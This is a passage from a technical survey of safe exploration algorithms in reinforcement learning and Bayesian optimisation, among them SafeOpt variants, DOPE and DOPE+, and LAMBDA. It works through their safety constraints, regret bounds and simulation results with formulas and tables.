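SafeMDP repeatedly selects the expander with the widest interval and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path. The rover knows where every action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe, so planning takes much less computation than under Moldovan and Abbeel's return constraint. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, up to the precision of its measurements, and never enters an unsafe state. The theorem does not cover reward, because SafeMDP is designed only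 to map the safe region. A rover with only one rock to visit would still survey safe ground in the opposite direction.

GoOSE, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), avoids much of this surveying. It takes its targets from another exploration algorithm, which may ignore safety. If GoOSE has already certified the target as safe, the agent goes there. If the target might be safe but isn't yet certified, the agent takes measurements that could help certify it. If the target fails even an optimistic safety test, GoOSE rejects it and the other algorithm has to propose a new one.

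Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the same distinction for an agent that wants reward over a long run. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, has one Gaussian process for reward and another for a safety function $g$, and it maintains two sets of states:

$$\text{pessimistic: } \ell_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h, \qquad \text{optimistic: } u_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

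Here $\ell_t$ and $u_t$ are bounds on $g$, and $s'$ is some state already in the same set. To belong to either set, a state must also have a route to it and a route back. The agent may enter only states in the pessimistic set. The optimistic set contains everything that could still turn out to be safe. Setting 5 in the example above would have been in the optimistic set before SafeOpt certified it.

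SNO-MDP first expands the pessimistic set and then maximises reward inside it. StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), had already separated these two stages for problems where the agent doesn't have to travel between options. Separating them makes the analysis easier, but the agent may spend a long time certifying states that offer little reward. The optimistic set helps it decide when to stop. The agent can plan as if every state in that set were available and gave the highest plausible reward. If the resulting plan never leaves the pessimistic set, certifying more states can't improve it.

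Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and reaches a near-optimal policy. Earlier methods for unknown safety functions guaranteed safety but not near-optimal reward, and a rover can stay safe by not moving. They tested the algorithm in a synthetic environment and in a simulation of Mars exploration with real terrain data. Like SafeMDP, it assumes that every action has a single known result.

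*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to actions with random results, such as a rover's skids, when the agent knows the probabilities of those results. In the method for discrete states, the agent must be able to reach a new state and return to the initial safe set without any possible skid taking it outside the certified region. If a move ends in the intended square 95% of the time and in the square to its left otherwise, both squares must be certified as safe. The paper also presents a less strict version for continuous states. Shinde and colleagues tested the approach in simulation and on a real robot arm, which had to handle objects whose response to contact was not known beforehand.

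### Where expansion stops

Every method so far assumes some kind of continuity. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, give a proof that explains why. Their agent has a model that lists all the next states it considers possible for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can keep within its constraints forever, whichever of those next states occur. The argument has four steps:

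1. Suppose that the agent has already enlarged its zone as far as the current model permits.
2. Any attempt to add more pairs then fails, because the model allows at least one of them to lead somewhere outside the enlarged zone.
3. The zone can therefore grow only if a new model rules out such a result for a pair outside the present zone.
4. But the agent can collect data only inside the zone.

No amount of data from options known to be safe can justify trying an option outside that set unless some prior knowledge links the two. Yang and colleagues conclude that this link requires continuity, and they assume a Lipschitz constant. Other kinds of prior knowledge could also provide the link. For instance, if the designer knows the equations of motion and is unsure only about the weight of the load, they can use measurements at low speed to predict what will happen at high speed.

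Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest zone that the model permits and using data from that zone, together with the Lipschitz constant, to rule out as many next states as possible. It stops at what they call an equilibrium, where the model permits no larger zone and data from the zone cannot make the model more precise. The agent may still be uncertain about everything outside the zone, some of which may be safe, but it has no safe way to learn more.

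In one test, the agent pushed a simulated object along a line and had to keep its position and speed within limits. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73, and Yang and colleagues varied the value the algorithm assumed.

| Assumed constant | Iterations | Share of the largest possible zone that the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

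Overestimating the constant by 10% added two iterations, and overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. The agent uses options it has already certified as safe to certify new ones, so if an early step fails, it never reaches the later options. The same would happen in the example with numbered settings if SafeOpt assumed a constant of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Setting 4 would then need a lower bound of 1.65 to certify setting 5, but its true value is only 1.6.

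The starting knowledge mattered just as much. The agent found 0.04% of the largest possible zone when it knew the exact dynamics only at a single point, and the whole zone when it knew them within two grid steps of that point. On a simulated pendulum with the default settings, it found about half of the largest possible zone. This could be because the equilibrium was small, or because the algorithm only approximates the second operation, which has no known efficient exact method.

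Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate of the constant and lowering it until exploration makes progress, but never below the true value. This advice is hard to follow without knowing the true value, because progress can also be a sign that the estimate has become too low.

Even with an accurate constant, SafeOpt can't reach a good region that lies behind an unsafe one. If setting 6 in the example were worth 0.9, setting 5 could be worth at most 1.4, which is too little to certify setting 6 or anything beyond it. SafeOpt would therefore never try setting 8, even though the operator could select it directly. Sui and colleagues accept this limitation and compare SafeOpt only with the best reachable option. SafeOpt can explore the far side only if someone provides a second starting point there that they know to be safe.

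### When the assumed bound is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee also depends on the multiplier $b$ being large enough for the interval to contain $f$ everywhere and throughout the run. How large that is depends on the norm of $f$, a number that measures how strongly the function fluctuates by the standards of the kernel. (Its full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm.) The user has to supply an upper bound on it. In Sui and colleagues' theorem the requirement is

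$$b_t^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ bounds the square of the norm and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about $f$. With $\gamma_t = 1$, 30 measurements and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone makes $b$ about 280. Hardly anything would pass a safety test with a margin of 280 standard deviations.

Practitioners have therefore used fixed values such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this invalidates the guarantee. To measure the consequences, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 measurements per run. The versions with a norm bound used a newer formula, which sets the multiplier $b$ to the bound plus a term for noise. This formula gives much smaller margins than the original theorem,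 but a function with a norm of 10 still needs a multiplier above 10.

| Version | Runs with a violation | The same, for the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
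| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Performance is the value of the setting that the algorithm considers best, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%). The correct bound eliminated violations, but almost a third of the runs never made progress. Doubling the bound for extra safety raised that share to two thirds. With $b = 2$, the violations were concentrated on some functions, so the average understates the risk for those functions, and a user can't tell beforehand whether theirs is one of them.

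The quadrotor flew 30 times with $b = 2$ without a violation. This shows that the method can work on hardware, but it is weak evidence for the guarantee, since about 96% of the runs with $b = 2$ in this experiment also had no violation.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to derive a numerical bound on the norm from the kind of knowledge that engineers have. Their own algorithm, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. If a measurement at $x$ gives the value $y$, and the noise never exceeds $E$, LoSBO certifies $x'$ when

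$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, so the true value at $x'$ is at least $y - E - L\,d(x,x')$. If $L$ and $E$ are right, safety is certain, not just probable. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose where to measure, so the user can adjust $b$ freely, even during a run, and a bad choice reduces performance without affecting safety.

LoSBO did best in the table, but it had an advantage that a real user wouldn't have. Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%. They gave SafeOpt the same constant and, in one version, the correct norm as well. Engineers can often estimate how fast a quantity might change more easily than they can estimate an abstract norm, but rarely to within 10%. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore enough, and its inventors suspect that it doesn't on some unusual functions.

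Fiedler and colleagues also propose a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, for problems with more than about three adjustable numbers, where checking every combination on a grid becomes impractical. It drops the expanders and tries the certified option with the highest upper bound. This is Safe-UCB's rule with a different safe set, so it can get stuck behind a dull option in the same way, which they consider acceptable in practice.

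### Estimating the bound, and other repairs

Another approach still uses the norm but estimates it during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the measurements, so the user no longer has to supply a number. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Such proofs need their own assumptions about the function, because a finite number of measurements can't rule out a sharp dip between them. The estimation is also circular because it requires measurements that already have to be safe, a problem Fiedler and colleagues raise about estimating Lipschitz constants. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice if their safety depends on a numerical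 bound on the norm.

The rovers have the same problem. Wachi and Sui's multiplier includes a norm bound for the safety function. Shinde and colleagues derive their Lipschitz constant from a norm bound, so a wrong bound would affect how far the agent extrapolates from each measurement.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* takes the opposite approach to LoSBO. Its method drops the Lipschitz constant and chooses the most informative safe measurement directly from the Gaussian process, which also lets it work without a grid. The user has one fewer number to get wrong, but safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process.

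All these methods assume that the function stays the same, so an option certified as safe remains safe. But motors wear out and patients' conditions change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adapts SafeOpt to functions that drift. When the adapted algorithm calculates whether a measurement could enlarge the safe set, it subtracts an allowance for change over time as well as the usual one for distance. An agent in a changing environment may therefore have to use some of its measurements on options it has already certified.

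## Separate margins for reward and cost in small decision problems

SafeOpt and its successors can try a new option only if it resembles one they have already certified as safe. Under a limit on expected total cost, the agent can also explore by mixing unfamiliar actions into a safe policy, as it did with A and B. Several algorithms do this in CMDPs small enough for the agent to count how often it has taken each action in each state.

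In all of them, the agent acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Every step has a cost between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a policy before each episode, and that policy's expected total cost should stay within the budget $d$.

### Optimism about reward and cost

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) adapts UCRL2 to CMDPs in an algorithm called OptCMDP. The algorithm is optimistic throughout, subtracting the margin from the estimated cost, using the highest reward consistent with the data, and picking the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set. This ensures that the best safe policy always passes the test, but unsafe policies can pass too. In the earlier two-action example, OptCMDP would choose B.

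Efroni and colleagues prove that regret and total violation both grow as $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ (constants and logarithmic factors are omitted here and below). Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore doubles the total violation. The average violation per episode goes to zero, but the early episodes are the worst. If the total grows exactly as $\sqrt K$, the first 1% of episodes account for 10% of it.

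The total includes only the episodes that exceed the budget. With a plain sum of the differences from the budget, an agent with a budget of 5 could alternate between policies that cost 4 and 6 and have a total of zero. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the plain sum for two algorithms that need less computation. Like many practical methods, these algorithms put a penalty weight on cost and adjust it after every episode.

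### Pessimism about cost

An agent that knows nothing can't guarantee zero violation, because its first episode might already exceed the budget $d$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore give the agent a baseline policy and its expected cost $d_b$, which must be below $d$. The difference $\Delta = d - d_b$ is the safety gap.

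The OptPess-LP algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward and a penalty of $(1+HS)$ times the margin to the estimated cost. It chooses the policy with the highest reward, including the bonus, among those whose penalised cost is within the budget. While the baseline's penalised cost is above the midpoint between $d_b$ and $d$, the agent plays the baseline instead. With high probability, the agent never exceeds the budget in any episode, and its regret still grows only as $\sqrt K$.

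The penalty is very large, though. With 21 states, 10 steps, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, it is 211 times the margin, and the baseline's penalised cost must fall below 3 before the agent may choose any other policy. The total penalty for the episode must therefore be less than 2, or 0.2 per step, so the margin has to shrink to about 0.001. This takes more than a million visits to a typical state and action on the baseline's path, and a logarithmic factor raises the number further. The bonus is even larger, at 2,321 times the margin, but it makes no difference while the baseline is the only policy the agent may choose.

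In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found this problem. The agent repeatedly returned to the baseline for long stretches, and its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) requires a different kind of prior knowledge from the designer, namely which features of the state affect cost. A delivery robot's battery use might depend on its route but not on which parcel it carries. The agent can then plan in a simplified model that contains only those features and still gives the right expected cost. Simão and colleagues point out that a policy from the simplified model is safe but may earn too little reward, while a policy from the full model can be optimal but has no safety guarantee. Their algorithm moves from the first kind of policy to the second as it learns, without violating the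 constraint, though nobody has proved a bound on its regret.

For problems where a safe policy exists but isn't known, Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer a second algorithm whose total violation stays below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. But the constant is of order $H^5S^3A/\Delta^2$, which is more than 100 million with two actions and the numbers above. An agent that exceeded its budget by the maximum of 5 in every episode would need over 20 million episodes to reach it. The bound also applies to the signed sum of violations, so cautious episodes can offset those that exceed the budget.

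### How DOPE chooses a policy

DOPE stands for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration. Its objective is a cost $r$ that the agent wants to minimise, separate from the constraint cost $c$, so optimism about the objective means subtracting from it. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. From the $n$ visits so far to state $s$ and action $a$ at a given step of the episode, compute the average costs $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ and the observed transition frequencies $\hat P$.
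2. Compute a margin $\beta^l = \sqrt{L'/n}$ for both costs, and for each possible next state $s'$ a margin
$$\beta^p(s') = \sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat P(s')\,(1-\hat P(s'))\,L}{n}} + \frac{14\,L}{3n}.$$
$L$ and $L'$ are logarithmic factors. The confidence set contains every transition model within these margins of $\hat P$, and $\bar\beta^p$ is the sum of the margins over all next states.
3. Make the constraint cost pessimistic:
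$$\bar c = \hat c + \beta^l + H\,\bar\beta^p.$$
4. Make the objective optimistic:
$$\bar r = \hat r - \frac{3H}{\Delta}\,\beta^l - \frac{H^2}{\Delta}\,\bar\beta^p.$$
5. Find the policy and the transition model in the confidence set that together give the lowest expected total of $\bar r$, while keeping the expected total of $\bar c$ within $d$.

The factor $H$ in the third step allows for the worst consequence of a wrong transition probability: the agent lands somewhere with a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The "double" optimism is the bonus in the fourth step and the choice of a favourable model in the fifth.

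Ordinary planning methods work backwards from the last step and choose the best action in each state. They fail here because the best action in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy spends in others. DOPE instead uses linear programming, with one variable $z_h(s,a,s')$ for the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in $s$, takes $a$ and arrives in $s'$. Expected costs are then weighted sums of these variables. The program requires that the probability of arriving in a state at one step equals the probability of leaving it at the next, and it keeps the transitions inside the confidence set with two inequalities for every variable:

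$$\big(\hat P(s') - \beta^p(s')\big)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; \big(\hat P(s') + \beta^p(s')\big)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y).$$

The policy follows from the solution by division: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is the share of the probability in $s$ that goes to $a$. This policy often chooses at random between actions, because the best policy in a CMDP may have to. (The appendix to *DOPE* prints "max" in front of the objective in the linear program. With a cost as the objective it should be "min".)

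### Why an optimistic model doesn't make the policy unsafe

It may seem reckless to test a policy's safety in a model that the agent picked because it looked favourable. The proof shows that the penalty covers this. Write $V_c(P)$ for the policy's expected total cost under the true transition probabilities $P$, and $V_c(P_k)$ for the same total under the chosen model $P_k$. Then

$$V_c(P) \;\le\; V_c(P_k) + \mathbb{E}_{P_k}\sum_h H\bar\beta^p \;\le\; V_{\bar c}(P_k) \;\le\; d.$$

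The first inequality bounds the error from using the wrong transitions. At each step, the two models differ by a limited amount of probability, and each unit of that difference can add at most $H$ to the cost. The second inequality replaces the true constraint cost with its estimate plus $\beta^l$, and the linear program guarantees the third. The sum of penalties is an average over paths in $P_k$, the model the agent planned with, so the agent can compute it without knowing $P$. With probability at least $1-5\delta$, all the confidence sets contain the true values and every policy is safe in every episode.

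The published argument needs two small repairs. First, Bura and colleagues allow for a distance of only $\bar\beta^p$ between the true model and the chosen one. The distance can be $2\bar\beta^p$, because each model can differ from the observed frequencies by the full margin, in opposite directions. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) include the factor of 2 in the penalty in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*. Second, they point out that part of the proof requires a penalty that never increases, but DOPE's can increase when new data make a transition look more random. They therefore use a somewhat larger penalty that depends only on the number of visits. Neither repair changes how regret grows with $K$, but both make the agent more cautious.

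### Streaming video on a budget

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a simulated device that plays video from a wireless base station. The device stores between 0 and 20 packets, which gives 21 states. At each of 10 steps, the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. The objective cost is 1 whenever the device has no packets stored, and the constraint cost is 1 whenever the agent uses the fast service. The budget is 5, so the agent may use the fast service in half of the steps on average. The baseline has an expected constraint cost of 1, so the safety gap is 4.

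With these numbers, the bonus on transition uncertainty is $H^2/\Delta = 25$ times $\bar\beta^p$ and the safety penalty is $H = 10$ times $\bar\beta^p$, so the bonus is 2.5 times the penalty. If $\bar\beta^p$ is 0.02 for some action, uncertainty about where the action leads lowers its objective cost by 0.5 and raises its constraint cost by 0.2. The 0.5 reduction can't offset the 0.2 increase, because DOPE keeps the two totals separate.

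At first no policy passes the pessimistic test, not even the baseline, so DOPE plays the baseline for an initial phase of $K_0$ episodes. The formula for the length of this phase gives

$$K_0 \approx \frac{S^2AH^4}{\Delta^2} = \frac{21^2 \times 2 \times 10^4}{4^2} \approx 550{,}000$$

before constants and logarithms. The value depends on the baseline, and *DOPE* isn't consistent about that: the main text sets the baseline's cost at 0.2 of the budget, as here, and the appendix at 0.1, which would give about 436,000. The experiments follow the formula, but the appendix doesn't state the number of episodes that came out of it.

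An implementer could probably shorten this phase, because the safety proof requires only that the linear program has a solution. The agent could try to solve the program before every episode and play the baseline only when no solution exists.

The guarantee also provides little information about performance before then. Regret in this example can't exceed 10 per episode. Bura and colleagues prove a bound of order $SH^3\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$, which falls below that maximum only once $K$ passes the same 550,000.

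### Why a small safety gap is expensive

Once the baseline passes the test, the agent can afford to give other policies some of its time. Let $u_b$ and $u_*$ be the most by which pessimism can inflate the cost of the baseline and of the best safe policy. A mixture that follows the best safe policy with probability $\alpha$ is certain to pass if

$$(1-\alpha)(d_b + u_b) + \alpha\,(d + u_*) \le d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{\Delta - u_b}{\Delta - u_b + u_*}.$$

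With $\Delta = 4$, $u_b = 1$ and $u_* = 6$, the agent uses the best policy in a third of the episodes. If $\Delta$ is 1.5 and the uncertainty is the same, it uses that policy in one episode out of thirteen.

The size of DOPE's bonus follows from this. The mixture performs worse than the best policy because it includes the baseline, and the bonus has to make up the difference, or the agent may settle for something familiar. Suppose the bonus is $b$ times the uncertainty, and the baseline's objective cost is $J_b$ against $J_*$ for the best safe policy. The bonus is large enough if

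$$(1-\alpha)(J_b - J_*) \le b\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,u_b + \alpha\,u_*\big].$$

With the largest permitted $\alpha$, this becomes $b \ge (J_b - J_*)/\Delta$. Since $J_b$ can exceed $J_*$ by at most $H$, DOPE uses $b = H/\Delta$, which equals 2.5 in the video example.

A bigger bonus makes the agent try uncertain actions for longer, including ones that turn out to be bad, so the regret bound contains the same factor of $1/\Delta$. The initial phase is more sensitive to $\Delta$ because its length grows with $1/\Delta^2$. If the baseline used the fast service 4.9 times on average, the gap would be 0.1 and the formula would require 882 million episodes.

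A baseline with a small gap may still be the better choice, because it usually performs better while the agent is playing it. When Bura and colleagues varied the baseline, the less conservative ones led to slightly lower regret. They conclude that the exact choice isn't crucial, but this can hold only while the gap stays reasonably wide.

### What the simulations showed

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and AlwaysSafe, averaging 20 runs of each. The first test had three states in a circle. Moving to the next state had a constraint cost and an objective value of 0, while staying had a constraint cost of 1 and an objective value equal to the state's number. An episode had six steps and a budget of 3. The paper describes the objective value as a cost, but then always moving would be best and would use none of the budget, so the test makes sense only if the value is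 a reward. DOPE had low regret, which slowed to $\sqrt K$ growth in fewer episodes than OptPess-LP's. Neither version of AlwaysSafe reached $\sqrt K$ growth in the episodes shown. DOPE, OptPess-LP and AlwaysSafe never exceeded the budget, while OptCMDP had low regret but exceeded the budget many times.

In the video test, DOPE's regret rose linearly at first, as expected during the baseline phase, and then levelled off. OptPess-LP's regret was still rising linearly when the runs ended. OptCMDP learned fastest but had large constraint violations. The three algorithms ranked the same in a third test, in which the agent managed the stock of a small shop.

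Bura and colleagues attribute DOPE's advantage over OptPess-LP to its additional optimism about the model, while Yu, Lee and colleagues attribute its better regret bound to a tighter penalty. The penalty seems to matter a great deal in the video test, where each action leads to at most three different storage levels and DOPE's margins are small for transitions that never occur. Leaving out logarithms, the main part of DOPE's transition penalty is at most about $28/\sqrt n$, compared with $210/\sqrt n$ for OptPess-LP. The experiments changed both the optimism and the penalty at once, so they can't separate the two explanations.

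All these results concern expected cost. Bura and colleagues warn that the system could still enter harmful states a small fraction of the time, which might be unacceptable in a power grid, for example.

### A tighter penalty

DOPE's penalty assumes that a wrong transition could incur a cost of up to $H$ at every step. This can't happen repeatedly, because an episode's total cost is at most $H$. Yu, Lee and colleagues use this limit in their algorithm DOPE+. They show that the variance of the remaining cost, summed over the steps of an episode, is at most about $2H^2$, whereas the earlier analysis allowed $H^3$. This lets them replace the factor $2H$ in the penalty with $8\sqrt H$, plus some additional terms.

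| Algorithm | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ |
| AlwaysSafe | no known bound | 0 |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$ | 0 |
| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$ | 0 |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$ | 0 |

The baseline phase also becomes shorter, scaling with $H^3$ instead of $H^4$. Even without a constraint, no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. If the safety gap is a fixed fraction of $H$, the regret bound for DOPE+ matches this limit in $H$ and exceeds it only by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

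These statements apply to large problems and long runs. The new factor is smaller than the old one only for episodes of more than 16 steps; at 10 steps it is 25, compared with 20 for the old one. One of the additional terms is at least $10^4H^2S^2/n$, which is very large at first. Yu, Lee and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a three-state problem with 30 steps, over 200,000 episodes and five runs. DOPE+ had lower regret and neither algorithm exceeded the budget. But with the constants in the theorem, that term would still be above 400 per step at the end of the run, while the budget for a whole episode is below 30. No policy could have passed the test, so the experiment must have used smaller constants. Like SafeOpt's flights with a multiplier of 2, it therefore provides little evidence about the guarantee.

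### Learning with and without tolerated violations

Besides regret, one can ask how many episodes the agent needs before it can hand over a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer this for a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Let $\rho$ be the largest safety gap that any policy achieves. The number of episodes is of order

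$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ if the policy may exceed the budget by } \epsilon, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\rho^2} \;\text{ if it may not exceed it at all.}$$

The first figure matches the known minimum for problems without any constraint, so a constraint with a little tolerance makes the problem essentially no harder. Removing the tolerance multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2/\rho^2$. In a problem the size of the video example, a policy that never uses the fast service has a cost of 0, so $\rho = 5$ and the factor is 4. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formulas give 168,000 episodes with the tolerance and 672,000 without it.

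The guarantee of staying within the budget applies to the final policy, not to training. Like OptCMDP, the algorithm subtracts its margin from the cost, and it compensates by using a slightly lower budget, 4.875 instead of 5 in this example. Some training episodes can still exceed the real budget. The final policy is chosen at random from all the policies used in training. Its expected cost is within the budget because their average cost is, but a user who draws one of the worse policies will exceed it.

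### Finding a better baseline safely

DOPE and DOPE+ still learn slowly for the entire run if the baseline is poor, even when policies with a much wider gap exist. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) removes most of this dependence on the baseline. It also allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, while transition probabilities and average costs stay fixed. The policy must meet the constraint in every episode.

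The MA-OPS algorithm first searches for a better baseline without considering reward. It uses an optimistic estimate of cost to pick the policy that could have the widest gap, then a pessimistic estimate to find the smallest that policy's gap could be. It stops when the pessimistic value of the gap is at least half the optimistic value, or when the original baseline already meets that standard. The resulting baseline has a gap of at least $\rho/2$.

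Until then the candidate policy may be unsafe, so the agent tosses a weighted coin before each episode. If the candidate's pessimistic cost $w$ is above the budget, the agent plays the original baseline with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{w - d}{w - d_b}.$$

With a budget of 5, a baseline cost of 1 and a candidate that might cost 9, the agent tries the candidate with probability 0.5, and the expected cost is exactly 5 if the candidate does cost 9. If the baseline cost 4.5, the agent could try the candidate in only one episode out of nine. Zuo and Stradi call the constraint "hard" because it holds in every episode, but within each episode it holds on average over the random choice between the baseline and the candidate. If the agent picks the candidate, the expected cost of that episode may be 9.

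After the search, the agent uses the new baseline to earn reward, and its regret grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\Delta\rho},$$

if one leaves out the numbers of states, actions and steps. The original gap $\Delta$ now appears only in the second term, which doesn't grow with $K$. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 5$, the part of the bound that grows is about a tenth of what it would be with the original baseline.

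Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can avoid either term. For the second term, they construct two problems that look alike at first. Two untried actions differ in cost, and which one has the lower cost depends on the problem. A policy that is safe in both problems can give these actions a combined probability of only about $\Delta/\rho$, and each trial yields information proportional to $\rho^2$. The agent therefore gains information of order $\Delta\rho$ per episode, so it has to keep playing a mediocre policy for around $1/(\Delta\rho)$ episodes before it can tell the problems apart.

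## Exploring with a learned world model

DOPE needs a finite list of states, but a robot that moves continuously or sees through a camera doesn't have one. Such a robot has to learn a world model and find another way to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Researchers at ETH Zurich built two algorithms for this, LAMBDA in 2022 and ActSafe in 2025. LAMBDA pursues reward from the start, while ActSafe first explores where its model is most uncertain, within safe limits, and pursues reward later. Both draw on a planning method from 2020.

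### Choosing the outcome as well as the action

UCRL2 searches for the best policy and the most favourable model together. With continuous states, a model is a function instead of a table, and this joint search is intractable in general. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, found a way round the problem with an algorithm called H-UCRL (the H stands for "hallucinated"). Their learned model gives a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$. Every model inside the error band then has the form

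$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the width of the band. The planner can therefore search over $\eta$ instead of over models. In effect, it chooses an action and then also chooses the outcome, as long as the outcome lies within the band. Ordinary planning software can handle this, because $\eta$ is just a set of extra controls, one for each dimension of the state, that cost nothing to use. The agent executes only the real actions.

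Suppose the model predicts that a push will swing a pendulum to 30 degrees, give or take 10, and the reward lies higher up. The planner sets $\eta = 1$ and plans the next push from 40 degrees. If that push adds 30 degrees, give or take 10, the imagined pendulum reaches 80 degrees, although the average prediction is 60.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simpler version that draws several random values of $\eta$ at each step and keeps the one whose next state gives the highest reward. This is easy to program but can miss an outcome whose reward comes only several steps later.

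Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL on a simulated pendulum that earned reward only near the top and incurred a penalty for every push. A planner that averages over all plausible models predicts too little reward from the swing-up to outweigh the penalty, so it never attempts it. Every method learned the task when there was no penalty, but only H-UCRL learned it at the highest penalty. On two robot-arm tasks with smoother rewards, all the methods did equally well, so optimism isn't always necessary.

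For Gaussian processes, H-UCRL's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But the regret bound contains the factor $(L_\sigma\beta)^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $L_\sigma$ limits how fast the uncertainty changes between neighbouring states. With $\beta = 2$, $L_\sigma = 1$ and 20 steps, that factor is about a million. The proof also requires a calibrated model, and Curi and colleagues say neural networks don't generally meet this condition, although one can recalibrate them.

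OPAX, the algorithm of Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, uses the same planner but drops the reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\sum_j \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_j^2(s_t,a_t)}{\sigma_w^2}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the dimensions of the state and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random noise. This sum is an upper limit on how much the episode can reveal about the dynamics. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian processes, the model's uncertainty converges to zero. The agent can then plan for new tasks without further practice. OPAX has no safety constraint, so it visits dangerous states as readily as harmless ones.

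### LAMBDA: one model for reward and another for cost

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, add the constraint. With $J$ for expected reward, $J_c$ for expected cost and $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of plausible models, LAMBDA's objective is

$$\max_\pi\,\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,p') \le d.$$

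The two inner maximisations can select different models. A policy's optimistic reward might come from a model where the goal is around the next corner, while the policy must still satisfy the cost constraint in a model where an obstacle is there instead.

LAMBDA's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), as in the Dreamer agents. It compresses camera images into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change. To represent uncertainty, LAMBDA tracks how the network's weights vary during training and draws five sets of weights from the resulting distribution, each serving as a separate model. It simulates 15 steps in each model and uses separate networks called critics to estimate the reward and cost after that. It then keeps the highest of the five estimates, separately for reward and cost.

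The highest of the five sampled costs is a rough substitute for a confidence bound. Even if the true environment were drawn from the same distribution as the samples, its cost would exceed all five one time in six.

The constraint itself is also approximate. LAMBDA subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight $w$ as it trains:

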